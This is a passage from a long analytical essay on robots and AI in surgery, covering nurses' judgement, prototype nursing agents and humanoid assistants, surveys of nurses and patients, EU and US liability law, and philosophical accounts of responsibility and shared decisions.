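SRT-H paused whenever it needed a new clip, and a person loaded one. Several groups are now building robots and software for this kind of work, partly because hospitals are short of nurses. Nurses make many decisions while they fetch, count and watch, even though these tasks look easy to hand to a machine because they seem to involve none. If a machine takes over a task, either the machine or someone else has to make those decisions.

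### Decisions inside small tasks

A surgeon removing a gallbladder might ask for "Prolene", a suture material, without specifying the thickness or needle. An experienced circulating nurse usually knows which packet to open. Müller, Bernhard and Wilhelm (2022), in *Usage of a graph database for the selection of sterile items*, designed software to make the same inference for a robotic circulating nurse. They gave it the records of 854 operations, including 193 gallbladder removals. Seven items matched the request. Surgeons had used one of them in 95 per cent of gallbladder removals and a thinner one in 12 per cent, so the software would suggest the first.

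That guess is sensible on most days but least reliable when something unusual has happened. A nurse who has just watched a vessel start to bleed might bring the thinner thread, or ask. Müller and colleagues suggest telling the software which phase the operation has reached, which would help. They also suggest that it could favour items that are cheap or near their expiry date. A hospital may have good reasons to want this, but the surgeon might not know that the choice of thread depended partly on price or expiry date.

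*Humanoid robots in the operating room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, 2026) describes how scrub nurses have to anticipate the surgeon's next step so that the right instrument is ready and the right way round. To do this, they need their own view of where the operation is going. They also guard the sterile area. If a sleeve may have brushed against something unsterile, it is safest to treat it as contaminated, but someone has to notice and be willing to delay the surgeon.

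A machine might well count swabs better than nurses do, since manual counts may be unreliable when staff are tired or busy. But when the counts don't match, the nurses must decide whether to recount, search the bins or tell the surgeon not to close. Raising an alarm takes more judgement than counting. The senior nurse who told a da Vinci surgeon that his patient was unwell had to judge that something was wrong and that it was serious enough to interrupt him.

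### Five software agents

In *Construction and prototype effect evaluation of a multi-agent collaborative system*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for operating room nurses in China. It consists of five software agents and has no robot arms. Each agent is a program that corresponds to a nursing position, handles one part of the work and exchanges information with the others.

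| Nursing position | Agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Head nurse or scheduler | Scheduling | Proposes schedules and simulates conflicts between them |
| Instrument or circulating nurse | Resources | Predicts demand, checks supplies and suggests substitutes |
| Circulating or anaesthesia nurse | Early warning | Tracks vital signs and equipment, gives warnings and suggests causes |
| Quality or infection control nurse | Quality control | Flags possible breaches of procedure |
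| Coordinator | Data interaction | Interprets requests in ordinary language and distributes tasks |

Nurses keep "final judgment and execution rights". Of the four decision functions, the agents mostly handle generating options and monitoring, while the nurses handle selecting and executing. The coordinating agent fits this division less well, because distributing tasks involves choosing who does what.

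Li and colleagues tested the prototype on four kinds of simulated problem, with 20 runs of each. It produced a workable solution in 19 runs when operations competed for equipment, in 18 when an emergency had to fit into the schedule, in 17 when equipment failed and in 18 when several specialties had to coordinate. The average time ranged from 22.3 to 41.6 seconds. Three senior head nurses gave the solutions average scores between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5. In a separate survey, 86 nurses who had tried the prototype rated it 4.32 out of 5 overall.

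The system's design gives nurses the final say, but nobody has yet tested this. Li and colleagues report no case in which a nurse overrode the system, but their tests could hardly have produced one. The system solved a simulated problem and head nurses graded the answer, so nobody had to accept or reject a proposal while a patient waited. In 8 of the 80 runs, the system failed to find a workable solution. A nurse's final judgement would have mattered most in those runs, but the study doesn't show whether a busy nurse would have noticed the failure. The questionnaire was also supposed to cover nurses' "sense of system control", but the published results give no score for it.

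How much that matters depends on the task. A head nurse can read through a proposed schedule, and half a minute is quick for producing one. But the system also took 35 seconds on average to respond to equipment failures, which include an anaesthesia machine breaking down during surgery. Staff would have to start ventilating the patient by hand well before then. If no spare device is available, the system may also recommend a different surgical technique. A nurse's final judgement is little protection against a bad recommendation of this kind, because choosing the technique is the surgeon's job.

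### Humanoids at the operating table

Other groups want to put robots in the operating room. Kernbach and colleagues favour humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, because operating rooms are full of drawers, touchscreens and pedals made for people. They propose introducing humanoids in stages, after the robots pass laboratory tests and trials in a simulated operating room without patients. In stage 1, the robots would clean and help prepare the room between operations. In stage 2, they would work closer to the sterile area, taking on tasks that circulating and scrub nurses do now. They would advance only after meeting preset safety thresholds, and the plan excludes high-risk surgical work until all the earlier steps have succeeded.

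The caution is sensible, but the plan ranks tasks partly by how close the robot comes to the patient, which is a poor guide to how much deciding a task involves. A circulating nurse three metres from the table may be the one who finds that a swab is missing. Kernbach and colleagues do recognise that a small lapse in sterility can cause disproportionate harm.

They expect some nurses to become "humanoid managers", who would supervise robots in several operating rooms, perhaps from elsewhere, and take over by remote control when necessary. They compare this to anaesthesiologists who oversee several rooms while nurse anaesthetists look after the patients. But a nurse anaesthetist is trained to recognise trouble and can call for help. A humanoid manager would have to rely on the robot to do that, or spot the trouble on a screen while watching other rooms.

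No humanoid robot has yet shown that it can make the judgments these roles require. *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that held the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. It kept the picture steady throughout, although it sometimes pressed too hard on the tissue. A researcher wearing a headset controlled its arm and did all the perceiving and anticipating. Even with a person in control, the surgeon and the researcher first had to agree on a common language, because doctors give directions relative to the patient. The surgeon thought that replacing the scrub technician with a robot that hands over instruments was "particularly interesting", but this was one surgeon's view after one operation.

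People also controlled the robots in two operations on pigs that a team at the University of California San Diego reported in July 2026. In one, a humanoid robot removed the gallbladder with a human surgeon as its assistant. In the other, a second humanoid took the assistant's place, according to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. A person still made the assistant's decisions in that operation, but did not stand at the bedside. Ryan Broderick, one of the surgeons, told ABC News that the robot "just fit into the space" where a human assistant would stand (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026).

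The university also quotes a surgeon who says such a procedure is just as precise as one with a specialised surgical robot. The measurements in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* are more mixed. People moving rubber rings between pegs made about as many errors with the humanoid as with a research version of the da Vinci. The humanoid followed straight lines to within about 1.3 millimetres but was off by about 10 millimetres on circles. Surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 millimetre. The team had to recalibrate the humanoids several times during the operations. Michael Yip, who helped lead the work, says one goal is an "autonomous surgical assistant", but the experiments provide no evidence about how well a humanoid would do that job without an operator.

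### Doing without the colleague

Engineers can also remove a colleague from a task by giving the surgeon direct control, as Intuitive did by letting surgeons adjust the gas pressure from the console. In *NeuroClick*, Hummel, Burzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in neurosurgery, where the surgeon looks through a microscope with both hands occupied and often asks someone else to change its settings. They built an earpiece that detects when the surgeon clicks their teeth together. Different patterns of clicks turned on fluorescent lighting, focused the microscope or took a picture.

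Twenty neurosurgeons picked fluorescent thumbtacks out of a block of gelatin, once using the clicks to control the microscope and once asking a physician assistant to work it. They rated their ability to control the microscope on their own at a median of 4 out of 5 with the clicks and 2 with the assistant. But they were faster with the assistant, with a median time of 136.5 seconds compared with 146.5 with the clicks. Errors and workload did not differ significantly. Thirty per cent generally preferred the clicks and 35 per cent preferred the assistant, while others said it depended on the circumstances.

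The assistant was experienced and had nothing else to do, which made delegation look better than it would on a busy day. The surgeons were also new to the clicks. A request to focus the microscope also needs no interpretation. Hummel and colleagues point to earlier research in which direct control helped surgeons searching through medical images, a task in which an assistant must keep working out what the surgeon wants to see.

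The study measured how well the surgeon could control the microscope, but a colleague does more than operate equipment. A spoken request tells everyone in earshot what the surgeon is about to do, and the person who receives it can question it. Nobody else hears a tooth click, so the team loses that warning. This matters little if the surgeon is only adjusting the focus, but it would matter more if the surgeon were silently controlling something that affects the patient directly. The study didn't examine whether assistants catch mistakes, so it can't show how often the warning would be useful.

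### What nurses say

For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues held seven focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul between April and June 2026. The nurses discussed hypothetical situations, including one in which an AI system gave persuasive but misleading advice. They were willing to use AI advice if they could check it against the patient's condition and delay or reject it. "We do not directly follow even what doctors say," one said. Another said that a nurse who followed the AI without questioning it would be at fault if the patient came to harm.

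These nurses believed that whoever is accountable for an act must be free to refuse it. They welcomed help with paperwork, transport and heavy physical work, but were wary of robots that would give medication or enter a patient's room unsupervised. One nurse wanted the robot to ask her permission before acting.

These findings describe what respondents expect to do. About 92 per cent of them had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care, and people may be less independent in practice than they predict. In the experiment with short written cases, the participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted these less than correct ones.

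Surveys of operating room nurses show more enthusiasm, but they are weaker evidence. Ye and Huang (2025), in *Opinions and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among operating room nurses*, combined six studies and report that 85.9 per cent of nurses expected AI and robots to reduce their workload, while only 28.3 per cent expected robots to replace nurses. The 28.3 per cent figure is the average of two Turkish surveys with 78 participants in total, 43 of them paediatric nurses. It excludes a Chinese survey of 378 nurses in which 57.2 per cent expected AI to replace nurses' work, although Ye and Huang included that survey in the workload figure.

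About 52 per cent of all the nurses in the three surveys expected replacement. The Chinese question was about the *work* of nurses, so the answers aren't strictly comparable, and not all of the Chinese nurses worked in operating rooms. These data can't show whether most operating room nurses expect to lose their jobs to machines. They also don't show how many would overrule a machine, since none of the questions that Ye and Huang list is about that.

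### Who can object

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (*Frontiers in Science*, May 2026) forecasts that surgeons will still lead operations but spend more time supervising, choosing which steps to delegate to robots and intervening when necessary. Scrub nurses would oversee robots that hand over and track instruments, and circulating nurses would coordinate fleets of robots that carry supplies. The article also predicts that AI will distribute information more equally among the team, and warns that "surgeon authority may be diluted" when a decision comes from an AI model.

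In open surgery, usually only the surgeon and the assistants can see the wound properly. Keyhole surgery put the camera's picture on a screen, so nurses could see what the surgeon saw and take on more responsibility. AI might extend this by showing everyone what is happening and what is likely to come next. A scrub nurse who doubts that the surgeon has a good enough view of the bile duct could point to a warning on the screen instead of hesitating to hand over the clips. She would depend less on her rank to be heard because everyone could see the evidence.

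In its discussion of ethics, however, the article recommends nearly the opposite. The AI would offer the surgeon several options with their chances of success, the surgeon would choose one, and the rest of the team would receive instructions. This would limit operational information to the "core decision-makers" and keep the chain of command clear. But a nurse who receives only the instruction has much less basis for questioning it, and the article warns of catastrophes when surgeons see themselves as the sole decision-makers and ignore their colleagues' concerns. The chain of command can stay clear even if the whole team sees the options, as long as everyone knows who makes the final choice.

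Better information also won't make up for losing the people who would use it. When a machine replaces a nurse, the team loses someone who watches from a different position, has her own training and owes a duty to the patient as well as to the surgeon. Software can issue a warning, but it is less clear whether a warning counts as an objection. Kernbach and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians may come to see humanoids as extensions of themselves, and a surgeon who thinks of the robot that way is unlikely to expect it to disagree with her.

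When software replaces one of the two nurses who count swabs, the safety of the count depends on whether the other nurse still counts for herself. If two nurses each miss one in 50 wrong counts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 2,500. If equally accurate software replaces one nurse and the other keeps counting for herself, the team is as safe as before. If she only confirms the software's total, the team will miss one in 50. The hospital's records might show two completed checks in either case.

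The nurse also needs a way to act on what she notices. The *Frontiers in Science* article proposes that robots accept voice commands only from "privileged users", so that a stray remark doesn't make one move. That is reasonable for most commands, but a nurse who sees a robot arm moving toward the patient's face should be able to stop it without first persuading the surgeon.

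## Who answers for a decision that a machine helped to make

If nobody stops a robot arm in time and it injures the patient, someone has to explain the harm and someone may have to pay for it. In the legal part of the 2019 paper she wrote with Steil and others, the legal scholar Susanne Beck says she thinks the programmer, the manufacturer, the hospital's management, the doctor and the nurses could all be liable in principle. The difficulty is how to divide the liability among them.

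One difficulty is that an injured patient may be unable to prove whose contribution went wrong, because treatment with a robot is a collaboration whose parts are hard to separate. Steil used the same feature to argue that teams and machines share decisions. Beck concludes from it only that the law needs rules for distributing responsibility and doesn't yet have them.

Standards of care for working with these machines are also missing. A doctor is normally liable only for falling below the accepted standard of the profession. Surgeons have long had rules for identifying the bile duct before they cut, but they have no settled rule for how often to check a label that software has put on it. Without one, a court will struggle to find that a surgeon was careless, and surgeons can't be sure how much checking is enough. Hospitals face a similar uncertainty. Beck thinks they could be liable for installing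 a machine that is too dangerous, and perhaps one day for failing to install one that does better than people.

Beck is most sceptical about the common demand for a "human in the loop", a person who must take part in the machine's decisions. The driver of a self-driving car won't watch the road every second, and a doctor who sees a computer's diagnosis may forget alternatives they would otherwise have considered. Beck regards such lapses as unavoidable and thinks it wrong to blame someone for them who often didn't choose to use the machine. The experiments on automation bias support her only in part, since a hospital can probably reduce the problem by having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

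### The electronic person

Beck would prefer the patient not to have to prove who made the mistake. She discusses a proposal that would achieve this by making a registered robot an "electronic person", much as the law already treats companies as legal persons that can own money and be sued. The people behind the robot would fund its account, and an injured patient would claim against the robot, which would represent all of those people.

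In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status, in the long run, for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, arguing among other things that it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots can do. Other critics suspected that it would help manufacturers escape responsibility. Beck's objection is more practical. Robots act on information from other machines, so if a hospital server sends a robot the wrong scan, it makes little sense to pay for the whole loss from that robot's account. She also thinks the law would still need other measures, such as compulsory insurance. That weakens the case for the new status, since insurance can pay a patient without anyone treating the robot as a person.

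The European Commission never proposed giving AI systems legal personality. In October 2020 the European Parliament took the position that they have none, and the EU's later laws on AI and defective products don't give them any.

### A vessel in the wrong place

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), a survey of public opinion, includes a hypothetical case that helps show what those laws do. A surgeon uses a robotic telescope that shows her where an important blood vessel lies, and she plans to combine this with her own knowledge of anatomy. The telescope malfunctions and shows the wrong position. She cuts the vessel, and the patient is harmed. Suppose this happens in a German hospital in 2027, with a newly bought telescope that finds vessels by machine learning.

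The patient's best claim would probably be against the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. The patient must prove that the telescope was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that anybody was careless. Rules from 1985 still govern machines sold earlier, so two patients injured by the same model could have different rights.

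Proving a defect in a system that learned from data can be very hard, but the directive gives the patient some help. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if he shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A telescope that shows an artery on the wrong side of the picture might count as an obvious malfunction. If it shows the artery 4 millimetres out of place, and the instructions warn of errors that size, the malfunction might not count as obvious, and the patient would have to argue that people are entitled to expect smaller errors.

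The surgeon may also have made a mistake, perhaps by ignoring a pulse in the tissue that didn't match the display. If the defect contributed to the injury too, her mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can try to recover some of the money from her or the hospital under national law. This gives the patient much of what Beck wanted, because the patient can be paid without first separating the surgeon's part in the injury from the robot's.

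The telescope must still have been defective. If it was as safe as anyone could expect, his remaining claim is against the surgeon or the hospital. National law governs that claim and generally requires fault, so the problem of missing standards returns. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove where AI is involved, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Oversight, postponed

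The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is meant to prevent harm and gives the patient no right to compensation. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

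This answers only part of Beck's complaint about the human in the loop. The manufacturer and the hospital have duties of their own and can't leave everything to the clinician, but a surgeon may know that people over-trust displays and still be unable to tell when a particular display is wrong.

These duties won't yet apply to the telescope in 2027. The European Union has amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the regulation postpones the duties in the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains both articles. Manufacturers of regulated products with high-risk AI, including many medical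 devices, now have until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year longer than before.

The official reasons for the delay include a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the reform mostly postponed the Act's demands, which remain excessive. The delay also disadvantages patients. The new liability directive presumes that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but a patient can't invoke that presumption for a breach of the oversight duties until those duties apply.

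The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways AI inside a product counts as high-risk. The manufacturer must now intend the AI to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and functions that only assist the user don't count. A warning that a vessel is near clearly fits. A tool that suggests a path to the target is harder to classify if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience, although a surgeon who follows the path could injure the same vessel. Such a tool may still be high-risk if it is a medical device in its own right.

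Medical devices might leave this part of the AI Act before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules on medical devices and change the AI Act's list of product laws. Germany's association of TÜV testing companies warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this would amount to an exit for the whole sector. The association has an interest in the matter because its members test products for a living, but the Omnibus set a precedent by moving machinery to a sectoral approach, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. As of late November, Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

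### The same case in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts apply the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer that has adequately informed the doctor of a device's risks doesn't also have to warn the patient. The telescope's manufacturer could point to a line in the manual about positional errors and argue that the surgeon knew the danger. But the doctrine is about warnings, so it helps less if the telescope was badly designed or broken.

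In a 2017 case about the da Vinci, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon. A hospital decides which surgeons may use a machine and how much training they need first, and it can't do this well if only the surgeons know the risks.

### The responsibility gap

Compensation doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. Somebody usually can with an ordinary machine, but a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so in some cases neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. The machine can't be held responsible either. Society must then either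 give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

Most systems in use in operating rooms are not like this. If a faulty sensor causes the telescope to fail, engineers can find the fault and ask who should have caught it. The copilot proposed by Wang and colleagues would come closer, because it would keep learning from one operation to the next.

Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, reply that even with the most autonomous robots, people still position the patient, place the sensors, enter the data and choose among the strategies the robot offers. The paper cites research that attributes nearly 43 per cent of equipment failures in surgery to wrong configuration and settings. This shows that fewer harms fall into the responsibility gap than the word "autonomous" suggests. The gap remains,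 though, because a team can do all of this correctly and the robot may still have learned something dangerous.

A better reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. The owner of an aggressive dog, for example, doesn't know whom it will bite or when. A company that sells a robot that rewrites its own rules and a hospital that buys one both know that it may do something unexpected. They can limit what it learns, test every update, or decide not to sell or use it. If they skip these precautions, they deserve blame for skipping them, whatever the robot then does.

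If they took every reasonable precaution and the robot still injured someone, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a patient has an unforeseeable bad reaction to a drug. Matthias is right that such cases are possible, but they aren't limited to learning machines, and lawmakers can decide who should bear the cost without finding anyone to blame.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers and engineers would rather prevent the gap by requiring meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls nothing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later defined the idea more precisely with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least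 one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to surgery and proposes that the surgeon's duties should vary with the robot's level of autonomy. It uses the 2017 scale, which puts remote-controlled robots at level 0.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon must be able to do |
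|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces, scales and steadies her movements | Check that the result matches her intention |
| 1 | Corrects or resists her movements | Override the correction, with enough time and information to judge it |
| 2 | Performs a task she has selected | Watch without touching the controls and step in promptly |
| 3 | Generates a strategy or several | Understand the reasons for it, compare the alternatives and decide in time |

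A robot's level of autonomy alone doesn't determine how closely the surgeon has to watch it. At level 1, a boundary drawn by the surgeon needs less checking than one drawn by software that learned from data. At level 2, a robot that sews bowel needs closer watching than one that mills bone, because bowel moves with breathing and blood flow, while bone is rigid and predictable. Ficuciello and colleagues therefore want finer distinctions within the levels. Such distinctions are more useful than a rule that a human must be "in control", because they give a hospital something to train people for.

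It also gives a way to judge the surgeon afterwards. She may be responsible for harm done by an autonomous robot if she neglected these duties and could have prevented the harm by performing them. If she performed them properly, she can rebut the accusation, and attention may turn to other people. In the telescope case, her responsibility would depend on whether she had time and reason to question the position it gave and, if so, whether she did.

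The proposal has a problem where robots would be most valuable. Ficuciello and colleagues hope that automation will let less expert surgeons join tiny blood vessels, a task only a few specialists can do now. But perhaps only those specialists can tell when the robot is doing it badly. The paper raises training as a possible solution but leaves open whether it would work.

Ficuciello and colleagues suggest a new level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", for emergencies in which even a competent supervisor might do harm by slowing the robot down. At this level, a robot could plan and carry out a limited task without the surgeon being able to block it. Their example is stabilising a patient with a burst aneurysm, if a robot could one day do this faster than people. No such robot exists yet, but if one did, it would be unfair to hold the surgeon responsible for failing to stop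 it. The people who had approved it for this use, perhaps years earlier, would have to answer for that decision.

### Agreeing on roles beforehand

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose practical ways to settle responsibility in advance. One is a robot impact assessment, which would begin by establishing who takes part in the operation, what each person is responsible for and whether they have enough training. The assessors would then describe the robot and its autonomy, identify the laws that apply and list the risks with their likelihood and severity. For each risk, they would decide how to reduce it and who is accountable for doing so. Someone would also have to monitor the process and know where to report malfunctions.

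Another proposal, "Robo-terms", is modeled on Incoterms, the standard terms in international trade that fix when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. Robo-terms would similarly set out who is responsible at each stage of a robotic operation. Suppose a robot stalls without hurting the patient, and the surgeon finishes by hand and injures him because she is out of practice. The manufacturer could blame her, and she could blame the stall or the training, which manufacturers often help to provide. If the parties had agreed beforehand who must keep surgeons in practice for a breakdown, a court would have a starting point for deciding who is responsible.

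Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also want a standard system for reporting malfunctions and near misses, even when nobody was harmed. This system might do more good than the other two proposals, since the quality of an assessment or a contract depends on what people know about how the machine fails. It would need to give some protection to those who report, because hospitals hesitate to supply evidence against themselves.

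These are early proposals, and the paper acknowledges that Robo-terms need more work. The law would also limit them. A hospital and a manufacturer can agree on how to divide damages between themselves, but under the new directive they can't use a contract to remove the patient's claim against the manufacturer. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect a risk assessment to make surgeons and hospitals better "learned intermediaries" and so reduce their liability. In an American court it could have the opposite effect, because the manufacturer could more easily argue that it gave adequate warning if the surgeon had received a full list of the risks.

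Assigning responsibility in advance does not make the assignment fair either. A contract could name the surgeon as supervisor of a robot that acts too fast for her to supervise. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the passengers.

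### Whom people blame

The telescope case comes from the iRobotSurgeon survey, which tested whether the public would treat surgeons this way. In 2020, 2,191 people in 78 countries read five scenarios in which a patient came to harm. For each, they chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible. The researchers had also classified each scenario by who mainly decided on treatment, planned the operation and made the technical decisions during it.

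| What went wrong | Who decided, according to the researchers | Whom respondents blamed most often |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating by remote control cuts a major vessel | The surgeon throughout | The surgeon (67.6%) |
| A robotic telescope gives the wrong position and the surgeon cuts a vessel | The surgeon throughout | The manufacturer (69.6%) |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw although the surgeon programmed it correctly | The surgeon, except for technical decisions | The manufacturer (63.4%) |
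| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | The surgeon chose surgery; the robot decided the rest | The surgeon (45.6%) |
| A robot can't manage a complication during an operation it invented | The robot throughout | The manufacturer (36.7%), just ahead of the surgeon (33.4%) |

The researchers conclude that people blame surgeons even for decisions the surgeons had no part in, which supports Elish's worry. The last scenario is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The researchers list the robot as having decided on treatment, but respondents read that a surgeon refers the patient for the procedure. Some of the 33.4 per cent may have blamed the surgeon for that referral.

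The scenarios differ in what went wrong as well as in who decided. The description of the hip case doesn't suggest that the robot made an error, so people who blamed the surgeon may have thought the patient never needed the operation. Respondents could name only one party, and the robot itself wasn't on the list. The sample came from social networks and a website that paid people a dollar each, so it doesn't represent the public of any country.

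The first two scenarios are the most informative to compare. According to the researchers, the surgeon made all the decisions in both, but about two-thirds of respondents blamed her in one and about 70 per cent blamed the manufacturer in the other. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether the surgeon or the equipment had failed than about who had made the decisions.

Respondents volunteered that nobody was responsible in only 308 comments, out of 10,955 answers. The question invited people to pick someone, which probably kept the number down, but the low number still suggests that a responsibility gap is not the public's first thought when a robot harms a patient. In the last scenario, respondents disagreed about who should answer for the harm, and rules can settle that kind of disagreement.

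### Being liable and having decided

Whether a surgeon is liable and whether she made the decision are separate questions, though people often treat them as the same. An employer may have to pay for a driver's accident without having touched the wheel. The telescope's manufacturer may owe the patient damages although nobody at the company knew about his operation. A surgeon can also make a decision entirely by herself, choose sensibly and owe nothing when it turns out badly.

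The two claims also rest on different evidence. To find out who decided, an investigator needs to know who proposed cutting there, who ruled out the alternatives and who could have said no. Liability also depends on contracts, standards, the date of sale and a judgement about who can best bear the loss. Lawmakers could change who is liable by amending a statute, without changing what happened in the operating room.

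When a manufacturer points out that the surgeon remains accountable, that doesn't show that the machine had no part in the decision. This applies to Intuitive's plans for AI guidance and to Navab and Jiang's robot partner, whose designers also keep the clinician accountable. A hospital might have good reasons to hold one person accountable for an operation in which several people and a computer made the decisions, if only because the patient then knows whom to ask.

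Conversely, even if Steil and colleagues are right that teams and machines share some decisions, it doesn't follow that the machine should carry part of the liability or that the surgeon should carry less. Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?* that when a remote-controlled robot departs from the surgeon's command, someone may be legally responsible for a technical error. But they don't think such an error raises any question about the robot's autonomy in making decisions.

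Blame depends more on who made the decision than liability does, because it is usually unfair to blame people for what they could neither choose nor prevent. But people can also deserve blame for a decision made earlier and elsewhere. An administrator who bought an unsafe robot to save money may be more at fault than the surgeon who chose to cut, even though the administrator took no part in that choice.

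### What patients want to know

Patients have an interest in who decides, and compensation doesn't satisfy that interest. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had operations at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Fifty-six per cent were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation with a robot that performs some actions without the surgeon's direct control.

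The patients' willingness depended on what the robot would control. According to the results section, 43 per cent were highly willing to let it control the instruments, though the abstract gives 46 per cent. Fourteen per cent were highly willing to let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the process, and all expected her to be in the room. One patient, who would ride in a self-driving car, would accept a semi-autonomous robot as long as a human made the final decision.

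The sample is small and comes from one hospital. The interviewers also began by telling patients about the benefits of these robots, which may have raised the 56 per cent figure. The gap between the answers about instruments and those about disabling decisions is more trustworthy, because the same people answered both questions after the same introduction.

Asked what they would need to know before agreeing, 49 of the 50 said how the robot would be used in the operation, and 37 said how the surgeon would deal with a failure. Some compared this to being told that a trainee will take part. Beck also thinks that doctors must tell patients about the use of a new system and its unknown risks. "Your surgeon is responsible for everything" is a poor answer to patients' questions, even where it is legally correct, because a patient who asks who will decide where to cut wants to know whether the surgeon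 will look for herself or accept what the software has marked.

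## Whether a robot can be a party to a team decision

A pathologist whose phone call leads a surgeon to remove more tissue takes part in her decision, but few people would say they decided together. A surgeon and an anaesthetist decide together when they agree to abandon an operation. Each has a say and can then hold the other to the agreement.

Software that marks a duct or picks the next step can take part in a decision as the pathologist does. It would need something more to be a party to the decision, as the anaesthetist is, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Their theories are mostly about people who travel together, walk to the bank together or serve on the same court, so they need some adjustment to fit a surgical team and more to fit a robot.

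### Plans that fit together

Two strangers on a crowded pavement can adjust to each other so that they don't collide, and still not be walking together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains the difference by a shared intention, which he builds out of the ordinary plans of individuals. His example is two people travelling to Boston. With a surgeon and an assistant removing a gallbladder in their place, his five conditions are roughly these:

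1. Each intends that *they* remove the gallbladder, and not only that he or she does a part of the work.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Two travellers who each plan to throw the other into the boot of the car fail this condition.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they go.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
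5. All of this is largely in the open between them.

The theory is about acting together, but it also covers a good deal of deciding together. People's plans are usually partial. They settle on a trip now and decide later how to get from the airport. A shared intention gives them a framework for bargaining and deliberating about whatever is still open. A surgical team starts with the intention to remove the gallbladder and leaves open whether to X-ray the ducts. If the surgeon and the assistant talk it over and settle on an X-ray, they have decided together within a plan they already shared, even if their reasons differ.

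Surgical teams probably meet these conditions most of the time. Bratman allows intentions to be tacit, so nobody has to think consciously about fitting plans together. Teams with someone in charge can qualify too, since the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has extended the account to groups whose members intend to adopt a leader's orders as parts of their own plans. The openness condition fails most easily. When nobody answered the surgeon's question about converting in the Danish simulation, the team members may all have intended the same thing without the surgeon being able to know it.

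SRT-H, the robot that clipped pig gallbladders by itself, does best on openness, because it puts its next step into words people can read. Engineers could make a robot imitate the fourth condition by having it stop whenever the surgeon stops. But SRT-H's published design does not represent a "we" or treat the surgeon's intention as something the robot's own movements should work through. It would select "place second clip on left tube" whether or not the surgeon shared that aim or was even present.

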